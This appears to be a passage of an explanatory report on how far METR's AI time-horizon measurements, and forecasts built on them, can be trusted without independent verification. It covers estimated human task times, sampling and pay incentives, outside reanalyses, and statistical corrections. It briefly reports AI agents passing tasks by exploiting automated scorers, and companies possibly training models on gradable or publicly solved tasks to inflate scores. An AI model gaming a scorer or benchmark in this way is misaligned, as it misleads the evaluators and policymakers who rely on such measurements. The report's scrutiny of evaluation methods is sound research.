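# Can AI forecasts and evaluations from research organisations be trusted without independent verification?

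## What these organisations claim and what it means to check a claim

A handful of research organisations that do not build AI systems publish figures on how capable those systems are, how fast they improve and what they may be able to do in a few years. Governments, journalists and AI companies use these figures. Some figures are based on estimates, some on test questions that the organisations keep private, and some on company data that outsiders cannot see, so readers can fairly ask how far to rely on them when no one else has verified them.

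The best known of these organisations is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It tests how well AI agents (AI systems that act on a computer over many steps) work without human help. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022, according to Business Standard. Many AI developers have adopted safety policies that build on an approach METR prototyped, in which a company scales its safeguards to the measured capabilities of its systems. METR's chart of "time horizons" reaches a much wider audience. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) credit the chart with helping to prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

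Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers collecting data on AI. It now keeps public databases on AI models, chips and data centres, and runs its own tests of new models. It also created FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which statistically combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* lists Stanford's AI Index and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as partners.

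The AI Futures Project is a small nonprofit that mostly publishes forecasts and scenarios. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, leads it. Its first big project was *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress to superhuman AI. The forecast behind it draws partly on the growth of METR's time horizons, which one of the project's researchers discusses in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).

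The Forecasting Research Institute gathers other people's predictions and works with policymakers and nonprofits on how to use them. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects forecasts every month from 339 experts (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests leading AI systems before their public release, with access that companies do not give to the public, and shares its findings with policymakers in the UK and allied governments. It is now part of the Cabinet Office, under a reorganisation that the government announced in July 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*).

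### The time horizon

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the system works for two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

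METR starts from a set of tasks, 228 in the current version, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, describes one of the long ones, an eight-hour job to speed up a program for testing trading strategies, ideally thirtyfold, by writing special code for graphics chips.

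People are then timed doing the tasks. METR typically collects about four attempts per task, sets the failures aside and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For two successes, that means multiplying the times and taking the square root. Successes at 30 minutes and 2 hours give one hour, whereas an ordinary average would give 75 minutes. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, explains that METR prefers the geometric mean because it doesn't want people who take far longer than others to dominate the result. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead.

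The AI system gets the same instructions. It works inside a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. METR now launches six runs per task (the 2025 paper used about eight). An automated scorer grades each run, and METR converts the grade to a pass or a fail. Human reviewers also look at suspicious runs to check whether the system passed by exploiting the scorer.

All this produces a long table of passes and fails, with a human time beside each. AI systems pass most of the short tasks and few of the long ones, and METR fits a curve to the decline. Write p for the probability that the system succeeds and t for the human time in minutes. The curve is

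log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b log₂(t)

On the left is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, log₂(t) rises by one whenever the task gets twice as long, so each doubling of task length takes b off the log-odds. METR estimates a and b for each AI system separately: a sets how well the system does on a one-minute task, and b how steeply its success falls from there. At a success rate of 50% the odds are even, their logarithm is zero, and the equation reduces to a = b log₂(t). The horizon is therefore

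t = 2^(a/b)

Suppose the fit gives a = 3.6 and b = 0.6. Then a/b is 6, and the horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The same curve gives a success rate of about 35% on a task twice that long and about 15% on an eight-hour task. The success rate is 80% or higher only on tasks of about 13 minutes or less, a fifth of the 64-minute horizon. That gap is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

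"Half the time" is also misleading because it suggests a 50% chance of success on every task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. METR has also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It added this warning in May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart.

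### Measurements, trends and forecasts

Kwa and colleagues make three kinds of claim: a measurement of one system, a trend across many, and a forecast. They measured the horizon of OpenAI's o3, a leading model of early 2025, at about 110 minutes. They fitted a line through the leading models since 2019 and found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They then extended that line to forecast that the horizon will reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Evidence against one of these claims is not necessarily evidence against the others.

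If every human time in METR's data were double the true value, every horizon would be doubled too, but the doubling time would not change. For a related reason, Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the line more than the horizon of any particular model. A batch of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises all the models' horizons together. The slope is protected only against errors that affect all the measurements by the same proportion. If only the long tasks had inflated times, the newer systems' horizons would be overstated while the older ones' stayed the same, and the trend would be too steep.

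Accurate measurements can also give an uncertain trend. The paper's doubling time is 207 days, but 143 days for models from 2024 alone. These figures cover different periods, so they can differ even if every model was measured correctly.

For the forecast, some arithmetic shows what matters. Going from 110 minutes to 167 hours takes about six and a half doublings. At 207 days each, counting from o3's release in April 2025, a one-month horizon arrives around the end of 2028. At 143 days each it arrives in late 2027. Cutting o3's horizon in half, by contrast, delays the date by a single doubling, or about seven months at the slower rate. The slope matters more here than the starting point, and both matter less than the assumption that the line goes on at all. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software that extends METR's trend in the same manner, labels its dates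 an extrapolation for this reason: they hold if the trend continues. (A forecast can even come true on bad inputs, if a horizon that is too low and a doubling time that is too short happen to cancel.)

Anyone who draws conclusions about jobs or the economy from a time horizon must also assume that results on METR's tasks carry over to real work. Kwa and colleagues make their prediction about month-long software tasks conditional on that assumption.

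### Five ways to check a figure

People use the word "verified" for very different kinds of checks. The weakest is recomputation, which means running the original analysis again on the original data to see whether it produces the same numbers. Outsiders can do this with METR's work because METR publishes its analysis code and raw data. They would notice a mistyped result, or one that depended on a step missing from the published code, but they would repeat any mistake in the method as coded. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation (a penalty that holds a fitted curve back from extreme values), and rerunning the code can miss an error of that kind.

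Recomputing a number also does not check the wording around it. After the Forecasting Research Institute published *Introducing LEAP*, an outside reader who writes as titotal pointed out an error in how the institute had framed one of its survey questions, which rerunning the statistics would not have revealed. The institute revised its report.

Reanalysis keeps the original data but makes different, defensible choices about how to analyse them. It can show that a result depends on one of the original choices. Nguyen and Fithian first redrew METR's chart with a single value of b for all AI systems, then replaced the straight-line dependence on log₂(t) with a flexible curve. In the flexible version, tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than moving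 from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. But reanalysis doesn't correct errors in the human times, which carry over into every version of the curve.

Replication means collecting new data. A second team might time other people on the tasks, run the AI systems again, or write new tasks of the same type. This would show whether METR's contractors were unusually slow, or whether a result depended on which tasks happened to be chosen. The team would probably not discover a fault in the design it had copied. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program, and METR itself found that AI agents do worse on messier work. A replication with equally tidy tasks could produce the same result as METR's and overstate everyday usefulness by just as much.

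Finding the same figure in two places does not mean it has been replicated. Time horizons appear on both METR's and Epoch AI's websites, but Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes them directly from METR's analysis.

A test by a different method addresses the same underlying question with a new design. The ECI is the obvious candidate for checking METR's rising line, because it doesn't use human times. Epoch AI infers the strength of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together from the pattern of scores. If METR's line rose only because of how METR times people, there would be no reason for the ECI to rise with it. Checks of this sort bear most directly on construct validity, which is whether a measure captures what people take it to stand for. They are weaker where the methods overlap. Both METR and Epoch AI score AI systems on test tasks, so if developers have trained their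 systems on similar tasks, both figures rise without a matching gain elsewhere. If the two methods disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one is at fault.

An audit is an examination of source records and conduct by an independent party with access to them, and it ends in a stated opinion. METR has screen and audio recordings of many of its timed attempts. An auditor could compare them with the published times, read the runs that reviewers re-scored, and ask whether any finished results went unpublished. METR's stated policy is to publish a horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind, but outsiders can't see how it applies that policy. Even if every record were in order, the audit would not show that the tasks were the right ones. It therefore belongs at the top of this ladder for questions about conduct, but less clearly for questions about what the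 results mean.

An outsider can recompute a forecast or audit its inputs, but has to wait until the forecast date to learn whether it was right. The nearest substitute for waiting is a backtest, in which a forecaster predicts recent data using only older data and sees how close the prediction comes. *The Customer Is the Builder* includes a backtest of METR's trend, with the caution that it cannot validate the future path. Comparing a forecast with the outcome also requires the forecast to be definite enough to be wrong, and LEAP's organisers set out to collect forecasts that are precise and falsifiable.

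Doubt about the data is easy to confuse with distrust of the people who publish them. METR takes no money from AI companies, though it does use free access to their models, and readers will differ on how much that reassures them. Either way, 29% of the task times have no valid timing behind them. METR discloses its use of estimates and the 16-hour limit on the same page as the chart, but a figure can be carefully made and honestly reported and still rest on estimates. Evidence that an organisation wanted a certain answer would be a reason to check its figures more closely, but it would not show whether they were wrong or by how much.

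## Human task times: what was measured and what was estimated

METR lacks a valid human timing for 29% of its tasks, and the share is far higher among the long ones. It has timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. These long tasks matter most for evaluating the newest AI systems, which already pass most of the short ones.

### Who attempted the tasks, and what they earned

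METR takes its tasks from three collections. SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) consists of single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) has tasks that take from about a minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark) consists of AI research problems that take at least eight hours each. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, counts 66 SWAA tasks, 97 HCAST tasks and 7 RE-Bench tasks in the suite METR used in 2025.

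METR included the SWAA tasks because it needed very short tasks to place early models such as GPT-2 on the chart. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the 2025 paper, concedes in a note on the method's limitations, which METR published in January 2026, that SWAA is of lower quality than some easy benchmarks outside software. He argues that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds, because the long-run slope is about the same. HCAST matters more because it supplies nearly all the tasks that take between a minute and several hours.

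METR recruited its HCAST workers mainly through its employees' professional networks. According to Witkin, 140 people made 563 attempts, about four each, and they typically had more than three years of experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. METR reports that they averaged about five years of relevant experience, and that those who did software tasks had more than those who did machine learning or cybersecurity tasks. METR asked them to finish as quickly as possible.

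Participants earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses worth $25 to $150 an hour for quick and successful work. Everyone who succeeded at a task received a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time that all participants spent on it. The person who finished fastest received a further bonus of the full hourly rate multiplied by the same average.

For example, a worker might be paid $80 an hour for a task on which people spend three hours on average. If she finishes in two hours and nobody is faster, she gets $160 in wages, $120 for succeeding and $240 for speed, or $520 in all. If she finishes in four hours and someone else is faster, she gets $320 in wages and the $120 success bonus, or $440. If she works for four hours and fails, she gets $320.

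METR then discarded the failed attempts, which left 286 successful ones for the 97 HCAST tasks in the suite, or about three per task. (The success rate is not 286 out of 563, because the 563 attempts include some at HCAST tasks that METR left out of the suite.) Where METR had no reliable time from these workers, it used either an expert's estimate or the time someone took in a quality-assurance test, which checks whether the task works properly.

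### How many of the times are estimates

Kwa and colleagues' 2025 paper reported human baselines for 148 of 169 tasks, leaving 21 tasks, or 12%, without one. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of estimated times at 29% for the current suite of 228 tasks, or about 66 tasks. The share of estimates therefore appears to have more than doubled in a year.

The change from 12% to 29% can't safely be read as a trend, because the two shares may not count the same thing. A task can lack a valid timing because nobody tried it or because everyone who tried it failed. ErnestScribbler (2026) says in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that METR falls back on a rough estimate for tasks that no human completed. A count of tasks "with human baselines" might include a task that three people attempted without success, whereas a count of tasks with valid timings would leave it out. Quality-assurance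 runs could be included or left out, since they are real durations but not baselines in the usual sense.

The long tasks allow a cleaner comparison because METR (2026) applied the same label to both versions of the suite when it released the current one.

| | 2025 suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| of which METR timed people | 6 | 5 |
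| of which METR uses an estimate | 8 | 26 |

METR more than doubled the number of long tasks, but the number of those with measured human times fell by one. If Nguyen and Fithian's 66 tasks include the 26 long tasks with estimates here, about 40 of the 197 shorter tasks also have estimates, or one in five, compared with five in six of the long tasks. In the same release, METR changed the human times of 26 existing tasks, so it no longer uses some of the times behind the original chart.

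How much these estimates matter depends on the AI system. GPT-4's horizon is under four minutes in the January release, so it makes little difference whether a task it fails would take a person ten hours or fifteen. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, in the range where most of the human times are estimates. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the long tasks' times are more often "guesstimated" than measured, and that she does not take the 12-hour figure literally. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and she attributes part of that width to the shortage of tasks hard enough for the model.

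Cost explains much of this. At $50 to $100 an hour, one attempt at a month-long task would cost about $8,000 to $17,000 in wages, before bonuses. Four attempts at it would cost $33,000 to $67,000, and some would probably fail. Kwa writes that his team did the least work needed for a sufficiently robust result because building tasks and timing people were so expensive.

He defends the estimates by pointing to the length of the scale. The tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in human time, or about 13 doublings. If the times for the long tasks were all twice what they should be, one of those doublings would be spurious, and the long-run trend would hardly change. But he also passes on a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so a consistent error in estimating their times could mislead METR about how much progress sped up in 2025. Such an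 error matters much more over a short period. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025, have horizons of 60 and 320 minutes in the January release. That is a gap of only about two and a half doublings, so one spurious doubling would account for a large part of it.

### A small sample from one network

Witkin's main complaint is about the people METR actually timed. He calls it "unscientific in the extreme" to generalise from about three people per task, all from the same social network, to software engineers as a whole. He is objecting to both the size of the sample and its source, which have quite different effects.

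Three people per task is a small sample. If individual times typically differ from the middle value by a factor of two, the geometric mean of three times will typically be off by a factor of about 1.5, since on a logarithmic scale the error shrinks with the square root of the number of people. That is a serious error for a single task, but METR fits a curve through many tasks, and most of the error cancels if the times are too high for some and too low for others. Kwa says that the team tested this by adding independent random noise to the baselines, and that the results barely moved.

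Drawing everyone from the same network is harder to excuse, because timing more tasks would not correct the bias. If the people METR's staff know are quicker than other professionals, every measured time is too short. However, METR describes the people it timed as skilled professionals and does not claim that they represent the average software engineer. Kwa accepts that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would have been faster. He thinks METR's choices about whom to time and how to average the results could shift horizons by a factor of more than 1.25, but that they were reasonable and that consistency mattered most.

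Consistency protects the trend as long as people of similar ability attempted the easy and hard tasks. ErnestScribbler doubts that they did. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the times for long tasks are too short relative to those for short tasks, and the true doubling time could differ from the published one. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data. This looks like the doubt about the sample most worth settling, because it could affect the trend and METR could presumably settle it from its own records.

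Witkin also objects to hourly pay, because people earn more the longer they take. That would make the human times too long and the AI systems look more capable than they are. The bonuses partly offset this incentive. In the example above, the worker who finishes in two hours and wins the speed bonus earns more than she would by taking four. But once she has given up on being fastest, she earns another $80 for each extra hour. She could earn the same $80 on a different task, with a new chance of a bonus, but only if METR has another task for her. The pay scheme alone doesn't show whether anybody worked slowly on purpose, but METR's screen recordings might, since long idle stretches would be visible.

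METR seems to have accepted a different complaint about incentives. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* says that METR has played down its human success rates on the grounds that participants had poor incentives to complete long tasks. People fail at long tasks too, and the post argues that comparing AI systems with the human success rate at each task length, even using imperfect data, would be better than using a fixed 50%. Witkin fears that incentives lengthened the recorded times, which happens when a worker drags out a task and then finishes it. If METR is right about the incentives, they may instead have shortened the recorded times, because workers who give up on a task drop out of the data.

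### Attempts that ended in failure

Slower people probably fail more often, because they lose patience or run out of time. Dropping the failed attempts therefore leaves times that tend to come from quicker people, which makes the task look shorter than it is.

Suppose four people try a task. Two succeed, in two and three hours, and the other two stop after five hours without a solution. METR's method takes the geometric mean of the two successful times, which is about 2 hours 27 minutes. Survival analysis, a branch of statistics that doctors use for patients who are still alive when a study ends, would also include the other two people, recording only that they needed more than five hours. The median of the four times is then above three hours, however long the other two would have taken.

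An HCAST task contributor has objected to the dropped attempts and to an eight-hour limit on attempts. The limit makes the selection stricter because, if most people need twelve hours for a task, only an unusually fast person will finish within eight, and that person's time becomes the length of the task.

Kwa agrees that counting failures in this way would increase the measured task lengths. He says METR left them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

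This is a good reason to drop some failed attempts but not others. If someone misreads the instructions and spends four hours on the wrong problem, the attempt gives no information about how long the right one takes. But if someone leaves after twenty minutes because of a family emergency, survival analysis can still use the attempt as evidence that the task takes more than twenty minutes. METR dropped both kinds of failure. It could have kept the second kind, but someone would have had to read and sort the attempts. When ErnestScribbler put the failures back in, horizons rose by between 28% and 47%, while the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

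So this objection, unlike Witkin's complaint about hourly pay, suggests that METR understates what AI systems can do. METR's use of the geometric mean suggests the same, since Kwa estimates that an ordinary average would have made the human times about 25% longer.

### Newcomers and insiders

METR says its human times are probably too long in one respect, because its workers start each task without knowing its background. A professional who does equivalent work every day knows the code, remembers past discussions about it and can ask a colleague. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

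METR's workers and the AI systems both start without context, so comparing them is fair. But reading a two-hour horizon as two hours of an experienced employee's work can overstate what the AI system did. If an insider could do the task in thirty minutes, the system has matched thirty minutes of her work.

Low context makes the times too long for this purpose, and dropping the failures makes them too short. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel, because they may differ in size and change differently with task length. Failures are likely to be more common on long tasks, so dropping them probably shortens the times for those tasks most. The benefit of knowing a codebase might also grow with task length, or it might be a fixed saving of an hour or so at the start, which would matter less on a long task.

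### Objections to the tasks

In *How to game the METR plot*, Shashwat Goel points out a problem that would remain even if every human time were exact. Only 14 tasks in the 2025 suite took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered for that year's leading models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0% on the six tasks that took two to four hours, but Goel suspects that their length had little to do with it. Most were cybersecurity contests in which the player has to break into a system, and AI companies were wary of building up that skill in early 2025. A company that wanted a longer horizon could train its models on such contests, using HCAST's public task descriptions to decide what to practise.

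The suspicion about Claude is unconfirmed. But with six tasks, a model's weakness in one subject can look the same as a limit on the length of work it can manage, and more timing data would not distinguish the two.

Kwa largely accepts the point about the number of tasks. He writes that METR kept the suite small because it preferred quality to quantity, which was fine at first but was becoming a problem because the suite lacked tasks longer than two hours. He also concedes something close to the point about gaming, which is that AI companies can train on any task that a program can grade, so it is hard to write gradable tasks that don't overstate how well models do in real work.

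METR's January 2026 release showed how much the choice of tasks matters. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not improved. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random variation between runs. It believes the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, which it describes as a natural result of adding tasks without a rigid rule for choosing them.

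Witkin has two further objections to the tasks. One is that AI companies may have trained their models on the answers. HCAST's documentation says that about 34% of its tasks have public solutions. Witkin tried to find out how many of these METR had used. He could identify 35 of the 46 families of HCAST tasks in the suite (a family is a group of tasks with the same basic structure). In 11 of these families the solutions were public, and in another 10 the tasks were public but the solutions were not. He concludes that almost two thirds of the HCAST tasks carry some risk of contamination. But he counted families (21 of 35, or 60%), and since families can differ in size, the share of tasks could be higher or lower. The fact that a solution is public also doesn't prove that a model has memorised it. Still, if models pass some tasks from memory, their measured horizons are too long, however carefully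 METR timed the humans.

Witkin's other objection is that the tasks are too tidy, which METR had said itself. The 2025 paper lists how they differ from real work: programs score the results, there are no other agents to work with or compete against, resources are rarely scarce, a single mistake seldom ruins an attempt, and the environment changes only when the AI system changes it. METR also rated the tasks on 16 "messiness" factors. No model passed more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks METR should have made that its main result.

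This point has some merit, but the 30% is not directly comparable with the scores behind the main chart. METR rated messiness only for tasks of a minute or longer, which leaves out the very short SWAA tasks that are easiest for models. If the messier tasks are also longer on average, some of the low score comes from their length. Witkin also argues that we can learn almost nothing from METR's chart about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That may be right about knowledge work in general, but the chart may still be useful evidence about software tasks. Kwa agrees that people overstate the precision of the horizons and draw conclusions that the evidence does not fully support.

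### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, six months after its warning about the 16-hour limit, METR published an update with much longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) cover publicly available models and the skills that could speed up AI research. In the rest of the title, they describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

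METR's time horizon update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR had not timed people on all of the new tasks. Kinniment and colleagues cover difficulty estimation and baselining together in an appendix, and they include robustness checks and diagnostics for the time horizons. Nguyen and Fithian had called for such diagnostics six weeks earlier. They recommended reading time horizons alongside plots that show how well human times predict the difficulty of tasks for AI, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks.

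Researchers can test an estimate by comparing it with a real timing of the same task. This is easy enough for a two-hour task, but an expert who estimates short tasks accurately can still be badly wrong about a two-week project, where there are more ways for things to go wrong and more chances to find a shortcut. In January, METR had only five measured times of eight hours or more to compare with estimates. Those five may not be typical, because a task gets a measured time only if somebody finishes it, and people are more likely to finish easier tasks.

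METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially on tasks that a program can check. Newsroom America says that task length doubled every four months on the original chart, but that figure is closer to the recent pace than to the original paper's seven months. A reader who took four months as the old baseline would miss the speed-up. The speed-up also depends more on estimated times than the rest of the trend does, for the reason Cunningham gave.

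Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider a single design useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both reports can be true only if a design can clear METR's bar without being useful, so the progress over the year is probably a safer finding than the claim that no design was useful. In another task, models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

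Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is about to join the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the more creative tests. He was not surprised that models fell short on them and said that much more work was needed. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. METR's researchers judged the quality of the evaluation designs, so an outsider checking that result would need to see the designs and have other experts rescore them.

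## Reanalysis of published data by outsiders

Outsiders can redo METR's calculations from the data it publishes, but they cannot repeat most of its tests. The data files have a row for every run of an AI system on a task. They give the outcome, how long the task takes people, and whether METR measured that time or estimated it. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, counts 41,629 runs on 170 tasks in the files for the 2025 suite and 24,008 runs on 228 tasks in those for the January 2026 suite.

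According to METR, outsiders can read the instructions and solutions for only 34 of the 228 tasks: one of the 66 SWAA tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks. Keeping the rest private makes it harder for AI companies to train on them. Outsiders can still find faults in how a horizon is calculated from passes and human times, but without seeing a task they usually can't tell whether its instructions were confusing or its scorer rejected a correct answer.

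Nguyen and Fithian redrew METR's chart from the public files, using a slightly simpler curve, and got horizons close to METR's. Disagreements arise over how long the tasks take humans and over the shape of the curve.

### Which timing errors change the trend

Some errors in the human times matter much more than others. Suppose that METR records a time R for a task and that the true time T is

T = c × R^g

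with both in hours. The number c stands for an error that affects every task in the same proportion. If METR's workers took twice as long as they should have on everything, c is 0.5 and g is 1. The exponent g stands for an error that changes with task length. When g is below 1, the recorded times exaggerate long tasks more than short ones.

Taking logarithms gives log₂T = log₂c + g log₂R. METR's curve is a straight line in the logarithm of time, so it stays straight when true times replace recorded ones. A horizon of h becomes c × h^g. When two AI systems are compared, c cancels out and g multiplies the number of doublings between them. The true doubling time is therefore the published one divided by g.

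A horizon that grows from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months doubles four times, or once every four months. The table shows how different errors would change this trend, and how long the horizon would then take to reach one working month (167 hours) if growth continued at the same pace.

| Correction to the human times | Horizon at the start | Horizon after 16 months | Doubling time | Further wait for 167 hours |
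|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 hour | 16 hours | 4 months | 13.5 months |
| Halve every time (c = 0.5) | 30 minutes | 8 hours | 4 months | 17.5 months |
| Halve the 16-hour times only (g = 0.75) | 1 hour | 8 hours | 5.3 months | 23.4 months |
| Double the 16-hour times only (g = 1.25) | 1 hour | 32 hours | 3.2 months | 7.6 months |

In the rows where g changes, one-hour tasks keep their recorded time, and the times for tasks between one and 16 hours change by less than those for 16-hour tasks. With g at 0.75, a four-hour task's time falls to about 2 hours 50 minutes. Halving only the longest human times delays the one-month horizon by almost ten months, compared with four months when every time is halved.

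ErnestScribbler tested the effect of such errors on METR's actual data in a post of 29 November 2026. METR treats each human time as exact, even when it comes from one or two people or a rough estimate. Carrying the uncertainty through to the horizons widens their confidence intervals by 14%. That adds little to intervals that were already very wide. Claude Opus 4.5's ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, as a commenter on *How to game the METR plot* pointed out.

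A systematic error has a bigger effect. If all the human times are off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons rise or fall by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at four months per doubling it shifts the date at which models reach any particular horizon by about five months. Counting the failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, which makes those dates only one and a half to two months earlier.

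The possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test without unreleased data, would be an error in g. If the people who did the 16-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the short ones, the true times would be 32 hours and the doubling time would fall from 4 months to 3.2, as in the last row of the table. So the reassuring figure of 10% covers the errors that the public data can reveal, and leaves out one that might be larger. (AI wrote practically all of the code for this analysis. ErnestScribbler has published it, so others can check it.)

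The human times matter even more when comparing AI systems directly with people, as *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* does instead of using a fixed success rate such as 50%. Its headline figure, about 840,000 years, is unusable as an estimate. Its author accepts that the horizons are very sensitive to METR's human baselines and that METR needs better ones. A stronger baseline has less effect on the date at which AI reaches human level on this measure, moving it from early to late 2026. The author mainly argues that METR's fixed success rates probably understate the pace of progress, so sensitivity to the baselines isn't in itself a reason to think progress is slower.

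### Random errors in the longest tasks

Errors that are too high for some tasks and too low for others mostly cancel, but not near the top of METR's range.

METR researcher Alexander Barry measured these errors in March 2026. He used tasks that more than one person had completed to see how much people's times vary. He checked the accuracy of the estimates on tasks that METR had first estimated and later timed successfully. About 80% of individual times were within a factor of three of the task's true length, as far as he could determine it, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four.

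Barry concludes that METR has probably overestimated how long most of its longest tasks take. Some tasks recorded at 24 hours may really be 12-hour tasks that METR overestimated, and others 48-hour tasks that it underestimated. But the suite probably has many more 12-hour tasks than 48-hour tasks, because its longest recorded time is 30 hours, so there are more overestimates than underestimates.

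Barry tried two corrections. The simpler one caps the human times at eight hours, which lowers recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%. The other, SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), adds noise to the human times, measures how much the horizons rise, and extrapolates back to estimate what they would be without noise. SIMEX lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. Barry warns against relying on that number, because when he added about as much noise as he thinks the data already contain, the horizon did not change at all in some simulations and rose by 150% in others.

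The correction barely changes the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, so it mainly affects the recent trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about a year before Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of one hour. If the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, as estimated before the correction, horizons doubled every 3.3 months over that year. With the corrected horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, they doubled every 4.1 months. Two models are a poor basis for a trend, but the comparison gives a rough estimate of the distortion in the recent pace that Tom Cunningham warned about.

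Whether SIMEX is the right correction depends on how the errors arose. Zhao, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, distinguishes classical error from Berkson error. With classical error, the recorded time is the true time plus noise, as when METR times three people on a task and all three happen to be slow. With Berkson error, the true time is the recorded time plus noise. For example, an expert might write down "8 hours" for a dozen tasks that do take 8 hours on average, though some take 4 hours and some 16.

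Classical error stretches the recorded scale, so that the longest tasks look too long and the shortest too short. Suppose that the logarithms of the true times follow a normal distribution with variance τ² and that the noise has variance σ². The true scale is then shorter than the recorded one by the factor

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

which has the same effect as g in the formula above. Zhao worked through an example with noise of the two sizes that Barry measured, and found that it inflated a related statistic by about 6% and 11%. If METR's trend were distorted to the same degree, a doubling time of 4 months would really be 4.2 to 4.4 months.

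Berkson error doesn't stretch the scale, so it needs no correction. SIMEX makes one anyway, because adding noise raises its curve under either kind of error. In Zhao's example it overcorrects by 5.5% to 9.9%. The error in the timed attempts seems to be classical, but the error in the experts' estimates, which most of the longest tasks rely on, could be partly Berkson. Barry's lower figure for Claude Opus 4.6 may therefore be too low, but the passes and failures alone aren't enough to tell whether it is.

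### The March 2026 correction and the shape of the curve

METR's code was supposed to find the curve that best matched each AI system's passes and failures. Until 3 March 2026 it also penalised steep curves, by an amount that grew with the square of the slope, so every fitted curve was slightly too flat.

A small change in the slope of the fitted curve can move a time horizon a long way. Suppose an AI system passes 80% of two-hour tasks. If each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.7, the curve falls to 50% at 7.9 hours. If each doubling lowers them by only 0.6, it falls to 50% at 9.9 hours. For a strong system, the flatter curve predicts a higher success rate on long tasks, which the system may never have passed.

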